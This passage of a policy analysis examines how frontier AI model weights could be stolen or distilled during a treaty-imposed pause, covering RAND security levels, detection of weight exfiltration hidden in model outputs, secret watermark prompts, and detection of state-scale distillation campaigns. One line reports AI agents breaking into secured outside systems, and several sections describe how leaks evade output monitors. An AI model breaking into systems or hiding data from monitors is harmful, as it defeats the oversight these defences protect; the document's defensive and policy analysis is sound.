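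The same article criticises the plan using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to overtake it. The article says this outcome ends when the trailing state comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. That fear would presumably also make a state less eager to train a stolen model further, but it might still steal one to use as it is.

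Others doubt that the lead can guide policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". But a larger lead also gives rivals more to steal. In *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion between Schneider, Lambert and Sun soon after Amodei's essay, Lambert objects that nobody can measure the frontier. This is also a serious problem for calculating the payoff from theft, especially when the best models are unreleased.

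David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, opposes slowing down because the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If he is right about the lead, one theft of the best American weights could erase it at once, at least for uses that need only the model. American developers would regain the lead within months if they kept racing, but not during a pause. This is a real advantage of racing, provided the next model is harder to steal than the last.

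ChinaTalk considers another way to slow down, in which developers keep training but wait longer to release their models, and argues that this would probably preserve the American lead because Chinese developers would have less to distil. But delaying each release by six more months adds about 7 points to the capability that a rival could get by theft but not by distillation. The argument therefore works only if developers can keep unreleased models from being stolen, and a rival will spend more on trying to steal them as the delay grows.

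## Protecting weights and establishing whether they have been taken

In 2024, no developer serving a model to customers over the internet could reliably protect it from a determined theft attempt by one of the most capable states. Better defences can make a theft take months or years, but the delay helps much less during a pause, when the stolen model doesn't go out of date. A treaty therefore needs rules for what happens after a theft, even though evidence of a theft will often be weak, secret or late.

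### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about how someone might steal a leading model's weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
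| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Encryption of weights in use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
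| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Adding layers reduces the risk of theft because a thief has to get through all of them. If each fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two fail together 9 per cent of the time, four 0.8 per cent and eight 0.007 per cent. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch several of them off, so the true risk is higher than these figures.

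RAND groups 38 ways to get at the weights into nine categories, which include misuse of logins, tampering by suppliers, physical break-ins and recruitment of staff. Distillation is one of the 38. Strong defenses against one category don't make up for weak defenses against another. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for states and similarly capable attackers, so a company used to defending itself against criminals may not have planned for them.

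At level 5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It supervises everyone with access and makes it impossible even for them to carry large amounts of data out of the room. It protects the weights as strictly as the American government protects top secret intelligence, and it makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. When something breaks, it accepts a longer interruption of service rather than connect an outside device to the network.

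RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Developers still needed secure hardware designed for serving AI models, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Some measures could take years, so a pause announced a few months ahead would begin long before the best defences were ready. Unreleased models are easier to protect because they don't have to serve customers, so a treaty could require developers to isolate them first.

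The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. The second view has some historical support, since American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. RAND assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, but companies are much harder to protect in countries whose own security services have a record of acting against domestic targets.

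### What the companies have disclosed

Developers' own security levels are hard to compare with RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, uses the company's own scale, so its level 3 need not match RAND's. RAND found in 2024 that company policies of this kind did not yet include concrete plans for security measures.

In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to training methods and other technical know-how. They say that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels, and could probably begin on level 3 now. This is a cautious judgement about the industry, so an assessor can't use it to determine how secure any one company is.

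On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask how their companies protect their weights. He also asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain access to them (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report). None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment. The letters suggest that even a well-placed member of Congress lacked a clear picture of how secure the weights were.

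An assessor would learn more from test results than from a level number. RAND's benchmark for level 3 includes attacks by an elite outside team that has seen the system's design and code, and level 4 adds repeated attempts to take the weights out. A treaty could require developers to give such results to its technical body in confidence, since publishing them would help thieves. The tests would also need repeating, because RAND defines its levels by attackers' capabilities, which improve over time. Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents broke into secured outside systems, a threat that assessors in 2024 could hardly have weighed properly.

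### Why few known thefts is weak evidence

Few cases of stolen weights are known, according to Reuters. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND says that most advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone finds them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A company may also keep an attack secret to protect its reputation, and a government may do so to protect its sources.

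The weight to give this silence depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let p be the probability an assessor would give to a theft before considering the silence, and d the probability that a real theft would be public by now. Then

probability of a theft, given silence = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

If p is 20 per cent and d is 90 per cent, silence lowers the probability of a theft to about 2 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, silence lowers it only to about 18 per cent. The experts' remark suggests that the lower value of d is closer to the truth for capable states.

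### Fewer copies, fewer people and encrypted weights

Holding weights at fewer sites gives a thief fewer chances. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 18 per cent with ten sites and 64 per cent with fifty. RAND considers that many other defences depend on centralising the copies first. But a provider can't reduce the number of copies in memory without serving fewer customers. If it has 100,000 chips in 72-chip systems, and each system holds one set of weights, it has nearly 1,400 sets loaded. It can only concentrate them in fewer buildings, which makes the service somewhat slower for distant customers and less resilient when a site fails. It may also have to stop letting customers run the model on their own premises.

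Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access to them. Others thought cutting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that limits what researchers can do with the weights can ease the conflict, because most work with a model doesn't require reading the full weights. Researchers can run tests and even fine-tune the model without being able to copy it. They still lose some speed and freedom, and the experts disagreed most about measures that affect productivity and company culture.

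They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. With this technology, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, so a thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it without the keys. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. It may require changes to data centres, and the developer has to trust the chip's designers and whoever controls the keys. Confidential computing could also tie the weights to monitored chips, as Baker and colleagues hope.

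### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, so stealing them over a network takes time, and a cap on outgoing data slows the theft further. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some called them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others said they were ineffective and would badly damage the service.

A provider has to send out a lot of text. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens a day in early 2025. At about four bytes each, that is 672 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte per parameter. An attacker who controlled the servers could try to hide stolen data in the model's ordinary answers, and a limit on volume alone wouldn't prevent this unless it also cut off customers.

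The defence tested by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, checks the answers. A separate, trusted server works out what the model should have written in response to a request, and flags answers that depart from this too far. Some departures are innocent, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that an attacker who stayed below the threshold could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. The time to take the weights is then

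days = size of weights ÷ (data sent per day × usable share).

For a 1,000-gigabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, this gives 1,000 ÷ (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days instead of one.

Checking takes fairly little compute, since a model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. The provider also needs to check only a sample. If messages average two kilobytes, a terabyte a day is 500 million messages. If 1 per cent of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would contain roughly 1,000 that did.

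False alarms are a bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues put the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent in one place and below 0.01 per cent in another. On DeepSeek's 168 billion daily tokens, that would mean up to 1.7 billion or 17 million false alarms a day. Either is far too many for people to investigate one by one, so the provider has to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to the provider.

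*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compares the earlier rule, set to raise an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category, with a new test that accumulates evidence across answers. The earlier rule flagged nearly every harmless series of 250 answers and missed every leak by attackers who lacked one piece of secret information about how the server picks its words. The new test raised no false alarms in these trials and caught all of those leaks, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Some slower leaks by better-informed attackers went undetected for all 250 answers, especially on two of the four models.

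Leaks that slow carry only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, all of DeepSeek's daily output would carry about 0.6 gigabytes of stolen data, and stealing DeepSeek-V3's weights would take nearly three years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still leak. Neither test protects against theft by another route, such as through an employee or a poorly guarded backup. The trusted server also needs protection from the same attacker.

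Rinberg and colleagues point out that by the time a slow leak is complete, the model may have lost its value. This is a good argument as long as development continues. With a gap of 5 points on Epoch AI's index, a stolen model normally puts the thief ahead for about 130 days, so weights that take 200 days to arrive are worth nothing. During a five-year pause, the same delay reduces the total lead only from 26 point-years to 23. Under a treaty that stops training, developers should therefore be expected to catch much slower leaks than they would otherwise need to worry about.

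### Establishing a theft afterwards

The owner's records can show that someone entered the network, reached the weights and sent out an unusual amount of data. RAND's level 4 protects such records in hardware, so that an intruder can't easily erase them. Even complete records may not show which state was behind the intrusion, and an intruder who read the weights may not have copied them all.

Intelligence can fill some of these gaps, for instance if an informant has seen the model running in another country. But a government may not be able to share this evidence without losing its source, and a source may turn out to be working for the other side, as the CIA concluded about one in the W-88 case.

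A match between the stolen model and one in use abroad would be more convincing. If a neutral party could compare the two sets of weights directly, the result would be nearly certain, because separately trained models don't end up with the same billions of numbers. Normally, though, the accuser can only ask the suspected model questions. Statistical tests can compare its answers with those of the original, but Rinberg and colleagues note that such tests establish only that two models behave alike. A model distilled from the original also behaves like it, so similar answers can't by themselves distinguish theft from distillation.

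Secret marks would help to distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled student. Suppose an owner trains its model to give odd answers to 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving each of them. Three or more matches would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests, and five or more about once in 750,000. A student would be unlikely to pick up the marks, since its makers wouldn't have known to ask the teacher those questions. The owner should deposit the prompts with the treaty's technical body before any theft, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing them afterwards.

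Further training might remove the marks from a stolen model, so failing to find them wouldn't prove that a suspect model wasn't stolen. Checking for marks also requires querying the model, which is easy if the thief sells access to it and very hard if a few military teams use it on a closed network.

### What a treaty could require after a theft

A treaty could answer a suspected theft with notification, a challenge inspection and finally the suspension of some duties. Each step does more harm than the last if the suspicion is wrong, so each needs stronger evidence. If W is the harm done by acting on a false suspicion and M the harm of failing to act on a true one, acting is worthwhile when

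probability of theft > W ÷ (W + M).

If a needless notification does a twentieth as much harm as an unanswered theft, a probability of theft of about 5 per cent is enough to justify notifying. If a needless inspection does a quarter as much harm as an unanswered theft, an inspection requires a probability of 20 per cent. Wrongly suspending the compute cap might do nine times as much harm as an unanswered theft, in which case suspension would require 90 per cent.

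A notification rule could require a developer to tell its government within days that someone may have taken its weights, and require the government to tell the technical body in confidence. States won't always comply, because a victim may prefer to watch the thief quietly or hesitate to admit that its defences failed. Even incomplete notification would help, because other developers could check for the same intruder and inspectors would know which model to look for.

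A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at short notice, at another state's request, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for. Inspectors could put the secret prompts to whatever model is running there without needing to see its weights. They would have to arrive before the operator switched to another model, but a late arrival would matter less if records of what the chips had run were preserved.

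Demanding the weights back would achieve little because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Penalties that restrict what the thief can do with the weights are more practical. Under the treaty, the thief could lose some of its chips, have more of the rest monitored, or be banned from any post-training of the stolen model.

Releasing the victim from the cap is the riskiest remedy, though it seems fair. At recent rates of progress, a victim would need about four months of unrestricted training to regain a 5-point lead. The pause would lapse during that time, and the thief could try to steal the new model too. A state that wanted to leave the treaty could also invent a theft as an excuse. Suspending the cap should therefore require someone other than the accuser to find that a theft occurred, and the suspension should end on a fixed date.

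### When inspections expose secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring shows whether a state is keeping an agreement but also gives rivals information they could use against that state. An agreement is possible only if some amount of monitoring is enough to catch cheating without endangering the state that accepts it. Where no such amount exists, two states may go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

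Inspectors who only count the chips at an AI site learn little that a rival could use, but checking what the chips do may bring them close to the weights and training methods. MIRI's draft bans taking data out of a training site, which protects weights much better than methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so an inspector could simply memorize one. The draft's requirement to report training code and data also exposes methods.

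Training methods are especially valuable under a compute cap. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, a state that learned a year of a rival's improvements could train a model within the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that would otherwise have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Strong security also makes inspection harder. RAND's level 5 calls for isolated networks and the protection given to top secret intelligence, and few governments would open such systems to foreign officials. The same measures would hide a forbidden training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting methods by dividing knowledge among employees so that few people know the whole, but this would also leave fewer people able to report a violation.

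The main reply is that inspectors could verify facts without seeing the secrets behind them. For instance, the trusted hardware that re-runs samples of a site's work could report only whether the samples matched what the operator had declared. Inspectors would learn whether a run was permitted but not how the developer had trained the model. If this worked reliably, it would satisfy Coe and Vaynman's condition, because additional checks would no longer reveal more secrets.

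The available methods all have drawbacks. Cryptographic proofs can confirm a computation without revealing the weights, but Rinberg and colleagues report that they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token even for Llama 2-generation models. At 100 seconds per token, proving one day of DeepSeek's output within a day would take about 194 million machines. Records of a model's internal calculations require much less computation, but a dishonest operator could produce matching records afterward for text from another source. Re-running the computation avoids both problems but requires a trusted machine with a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target.

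Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore a serious objection to close inspection with present tools, but a much weaker objection to counting chips. A treaty signed before better tools exist could begin with chip counts and sealed records. It could then allow more sensitive checks only after both sides had tried and failed to steal secrets from the trusted machines.

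## Detecting state-scale distillation from query records

A developer can distil a rival's model without access to its weights, so the defences that guard the weights don't prevent distillation. However, the provider's query records show who asked the model what, and when. Large campaigns form recognisable patterns in these records, and Anthropic says it has traced nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese companies. But a provider that judges accounts one at a time may mostly accuse honest customers, and it can't see when a developer buys conversations from someone else. Query records can give a treaty body good evidence of large-scale copying, but finding no sign of copying in them is only weak evidence that none took place.

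### Campaigns alleged since 2024

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

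Anthropic has published the most figures. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives counts for five companies that total about 190 million.

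| Published | Company accused | Exchanges alleged (at least) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Weeks to months |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Weeks to months |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Weeks to months |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
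| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Adding up the counts from the three announcements would count some exchanges twice, because the June and September counts both cover Alibaba's alleged activity in May and early June. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. It also says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

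These are a competitor's allegations, and nobody has independently verified them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the American claims about K3. On 30 September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI linked part of an effort to extract protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

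China's commerce ministry says the American claims are groundless and have no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports its argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry has a point about the technique. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. K2.5 is an open-weight model, though, so using it didn't require false accounts. The ministry's argument doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which would be wrong however common distillation is.

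### The American agencies' advisory

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and the FBI released on 8 September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

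Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so neither American model could have been used to train them. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they don't say so, and both American models still came out after the period they give. They also list GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough to have been used.

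The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights, so anyone could use it without access to a restricted service. Anthropic's records support the general allegation despite these mistakes, but an assessor shouldn't rely on the advisory to identify which model was distilled into which.

### Signals from one account

Monitoring starts with accounts that don't behave like a person or an ordinary business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the agencies' indicators, and SecureWorld adds the last one in this table. The right-hand column gives legitimate reasons for the same behaviour.

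| Signal | Honest customers who might also trigger it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | Companies running automated agents |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum | A team starting a large project |
| One subscription with the throughput of a whole company | A programmer running many coding agents |
| An unusual balance between subscription use and requests sent by software | A business moving from trial to product |
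| A sudden change in identifying details | A traveller, or a firm changing its network |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | A researcher testing the model, or a firm processing documents |

Round-the-clock use was a better sign of distillation when people typed most requests themselves. Customers now leave agents working overnight, so a growing share of legitimate use also runs around the clock.

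The volume from each account can also look ordinary. If the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter were spread evenly over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, each account sent about 26 a day, which an office worker could match. At its later peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account on average. A simple limit on each account's volume would catch that peak but miss the earlier pattern, so a provider needs to look at accounts together.

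### Links between accounts and narrow content

The agencies tell providers to look for coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts. Anthropic says that in the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic at coordinated times.

A single link between two accounts can be a coincidence. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-billion chance would connect about 50,000 pairs of honest accounts. Two independent coincidences that rare would connect practically none. But links are often not independent, because colleagues share a payment card, an office network and working hours.

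The provider then compares the prompts sent from the linked accounts. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Ordinary businesses also repeat the same instructions thousands of times when their software is built on a model, but they normally use accounts in their own name.

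Some requests are for grading work instead of producing it. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A monitor that measures only the amount of text would underestimate the value of such requests.

Another clue is how accounts respond to a new release. When Anthropic launched a model during the campaign it attributed to MiniMax, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly, but unrelated accounts seldom switch together.

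### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign. A detector flags 95 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags

25,000 × 0.95 = 23,750 hostile accounts and 9,975,000 × 0.005 = 49,875 honest ones.

About one in three flags is correct (23,750 of 73,625). The detector is accurate by most standards, but honest accounts outnumber hostile ones so heavily that a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

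Smaller campaigns are much harder to find. The table shows the share of flags that are correct at the same 95 per cent detection rate. The account counts come from Anthropic's claims about Alibaba in June, Alibaba at its later peak, and one Zhipu operation.

| Hostile accounts among 10 million | 0.5% of honest accounts flagged | 0.05% flagged | 0.005% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 32% | 83% | 98% |
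| 3,500 | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| 273 | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

Anthropic gives no error rates for its detectors in either report, so the rates used here are only illustrative. An outside assessor should ask a provider for its detectors' error rates before accepting its count of hostile accounts.

People could check every flag, but at ten minutes each, 73,625 flags would take about 12,300 hours, or a year's work for seven people. Repeated screening would add to that work. If the detector ran every week and made its mistakes at random, it would flag nearly a quarter of all honest accounts at least once a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same heavy users.

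Judging linked accounts as a group works far better. The detector would flag an average of 19 accounts in a group of 20 hostile ones. If its errors were independent, it would flag three or more accounts in only about one of every 7,500 groups of 20 honest ones. The errors won't be independent if all 20 accounts belong to one company running the same agents at night, so a person should still look at the group before the provider takes any drastic step.

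Detection also has to be quick. Collecting 800,000 exchanges, the number of R1's fine-tuning examples, would take little more than six hours at the peak rate alleged against Alibaba. Signals based on volume are therefore more useful for exposing habitual copying by an industry than for stopping one short, targeted collection.

### Attributing a campaign

Providers can sometimes link accounts to a named organisation. Anthropic says it did so using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans.

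If Anthropic describes this evidence accurately, it strongly indicates who sent the requests. But several companies may use the same reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of an account's requests to one company.

The records give less evidence of what happened to the answers. The provider can't see the training run, and a company that resells Claude's answers produces much the same traffic as one that saves them for training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains from distillation were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely.

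Evidence of government involvement is weaker still. The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that they present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence that the state directed anyone.

### Responses and their cost to honest users

The evidence that banning accounts stops distillation is poor. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Identifying a campaign doesn't seem to end it either, judging by Anthropic's own counts. If it counted the same way in June and September, at least 122 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or had not been detected by that date.

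**Identity checks** make each new account harder to open. Anthropic requires them when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail. In the example above, checking only flagged accounts would inconvenience about 50,000 honest customers instead of nearly 10 million. Most would find this a modest burden, but some lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to give them to a foreign company. Anthropic has published no figures on how much the checks reduce distillation. Some of the access came through credentials stolen from legitimate businesses, so the checks also depend on help from customers.

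**Altered answers** are riskier. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers, vary the style of answers, reach correct answers by different routes, or quietly switch those users to a weaker model. If only one flag in three is right, the provider would give worse service to two honest customers for every distiller. As with a suspected theft, this is worthwhile only if degrading an honest account does less than half the harm of leaving a hostile one alone.

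Secrecy adds to the harm because honest heavy users can't tell whether the provider is giving them worse answers, a concern SecureWorld also raises. A company might then rely on a poor answer in medicine or engineering. The agencies say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of changes. A treaty's inspectors would need a guarantee of the same notice, or they might test a weakened model by mistake. Providers should reserve serious alterations for confirmed distillation campaigns. Varying the style of a correct answer, or the route to it, harms users less but probably also gives the model less protection.

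The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. The technique was designed to hide the influence of individual records in a data set. A general skill is evident across many answers, so hiding it would probably take enough noise to make the model noticeably worse for all users.

The evidence for **hiding reasoning** is stronger. In *The Distillation Game*, students gained less from summaries of a teacher's reasoning than from the full text, but they still improved. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages before that reasoning. As a result, honest users can no longer check the full reasoning, and some developers lose control over how their software manages long conversations. The protection is also incomplete. Anthropic reports that nearly all of one developer's attempts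 to extract Claude's reasoning failed, but the few that succeeded were enough to support a larger campaign.

The best sign that a safeguard can change a distiller's behaviour comes from a different measure, restrictions on cybersecurity work. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because these restrictions spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. One provider's protection therefore moved the problem to less protected models, which is a good argument for common standards.

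**Marks that survive in a student** could provide evidence after training. A provider might make its model slightly favour one of two equally good words, according to a secret rule. A student trained on enough of that text could pick up the same bias. Suppose an unmarked model follows the rule in half of all choices and the student in 52 per cent. After 10,000 choices, the student's excess is four times the size of the usual random variation:

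(0.52 − 0.50) × √10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 4.

An unmarked model would score that high about once in 30,000 tests. If the student had learned mostly from other text and its bias were only a tenth as large, the test would need a million choices, a hundred times as many.

Such marks barely affect honest users if the bias is slight. But a match shows only that the student learned from marked text, which could have come from public web pages. DeepSeek gives this explanation for traces of OpenAI's answers in V3. A negative test wouldn't rule out distillation, just as it wouldn't rule out a stolen copy. Anthropic's published attributions rely on evidence from accounts and infrastructure. Marks are a promising addition to that evidence, but they have yet to be shown to work on real students.

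**Sharing information between companies** helps because each provider sees only part of a campaign. In Zhipu's cybersecurity campaign, most of the copying targeted the other American company's model, while Anthropic mainly saw requests for Claude to grade the results. By combining what they saw, the two companies could understand the whole operation, which neither could have seen alone.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic thinks American antitrust rules still make this harder, and has asked Congress to help. The White House also plans to share information with companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS. With this sharing, one provider's false alarm could shut an honest customer out of every leading model. Companies should share the evidence, but each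 should decide for itself whether to block a customer, and customers who lose access should be able to appeal.

Targeted identity checks and shared evidence offer the best balance between protection and drawbacks, and hiding the model's reasoning also helps. Such safeguards may partly explain the delays that Reuters reported in late 2026, but the delays don't show which safeguards worked.

### Purchased conversations

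A developer can also train on a rival model's answers without querying the model itself. Some apps and resellers that connect people to a model save and sell their customers' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training material included transcripts from such vendors, and that resellers often save conversations without their users' knowledge or consent.

The provider's records may contain every one of these exchanges, but nothing in them looks unusual, because the questions came from ordinary people doing their own work. The sale happened later, on somebody else's computers. Better detection of suspicious queries therefore wouldn't help, and Tom's Hardware describes the purchase of conversation logs as hard to stop. Counts such as Anthropic's also leave out this part of the copying.

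Purchased conversations contain whatever users happened to ask, so they may cover a particular skill thinly, and any reasoning in them will usually be a summary. But they record real work, including mistakes and corrections, which invented questions may not reproduce well.

Providers can bar apps and resellers from selling transcripts as a condition of access, and audit the larger ones. Governments can enforce privacy law against companies that sell conversations without consent. Watermarks would also help, since a provider can put them in every answer and they would remain in the text after a sale.

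### When a state is behind the queries

A government that organised distillation itself would be harder to detect than a company trying to save money. Governments issue identity documents, so checking them would establish less. A government could also divide the queries among several organisations, each with a modest amount of traffic. It might keep the student model secret, in which case investigators could not compare the queries with a product launch or test the model for marks.

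Punishment might also deter states less than companies. A company suffers directly when it loses access to a model or a foreign market, but a state may accept those losses for a military advantage. The US Treasury Secretary said in July that sanctions and trade restrictions were "on the table", according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

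The published evidence so far fits companies acting for their own benefit better than a state-directed campaign. Anthropic says the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance footage from a user it thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military. Requests from DeepSeek's customers included work on a Chinese police database. A government directing the operation is unlikely to have wanted to send such material to an American company. Some officials may still have known about the copying and allowed it, and Reuters' documents show that Beijing encourages distillation in general.

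Under a treaty, a state is normally responsible for making companies on its territory obey, so an assessor who can show that a company distilled a rival's model doesn't need to prove that a minister ordered it. The state's responsibility grows if it receives good evidence of this and does nothing.

### What a treaty body could add

A treaty would first need to define what it forbids. Distillation is legal and common, and a ban on learning from any other model's output would prohibit thousands of harmless projects. A narrower rule could forbid using false identities or stolen credentials to collect another party's model outputs on a large scale, and training on those outputs. Some agreement may be possible. Khaleej Times, citing an American official, reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft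 of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

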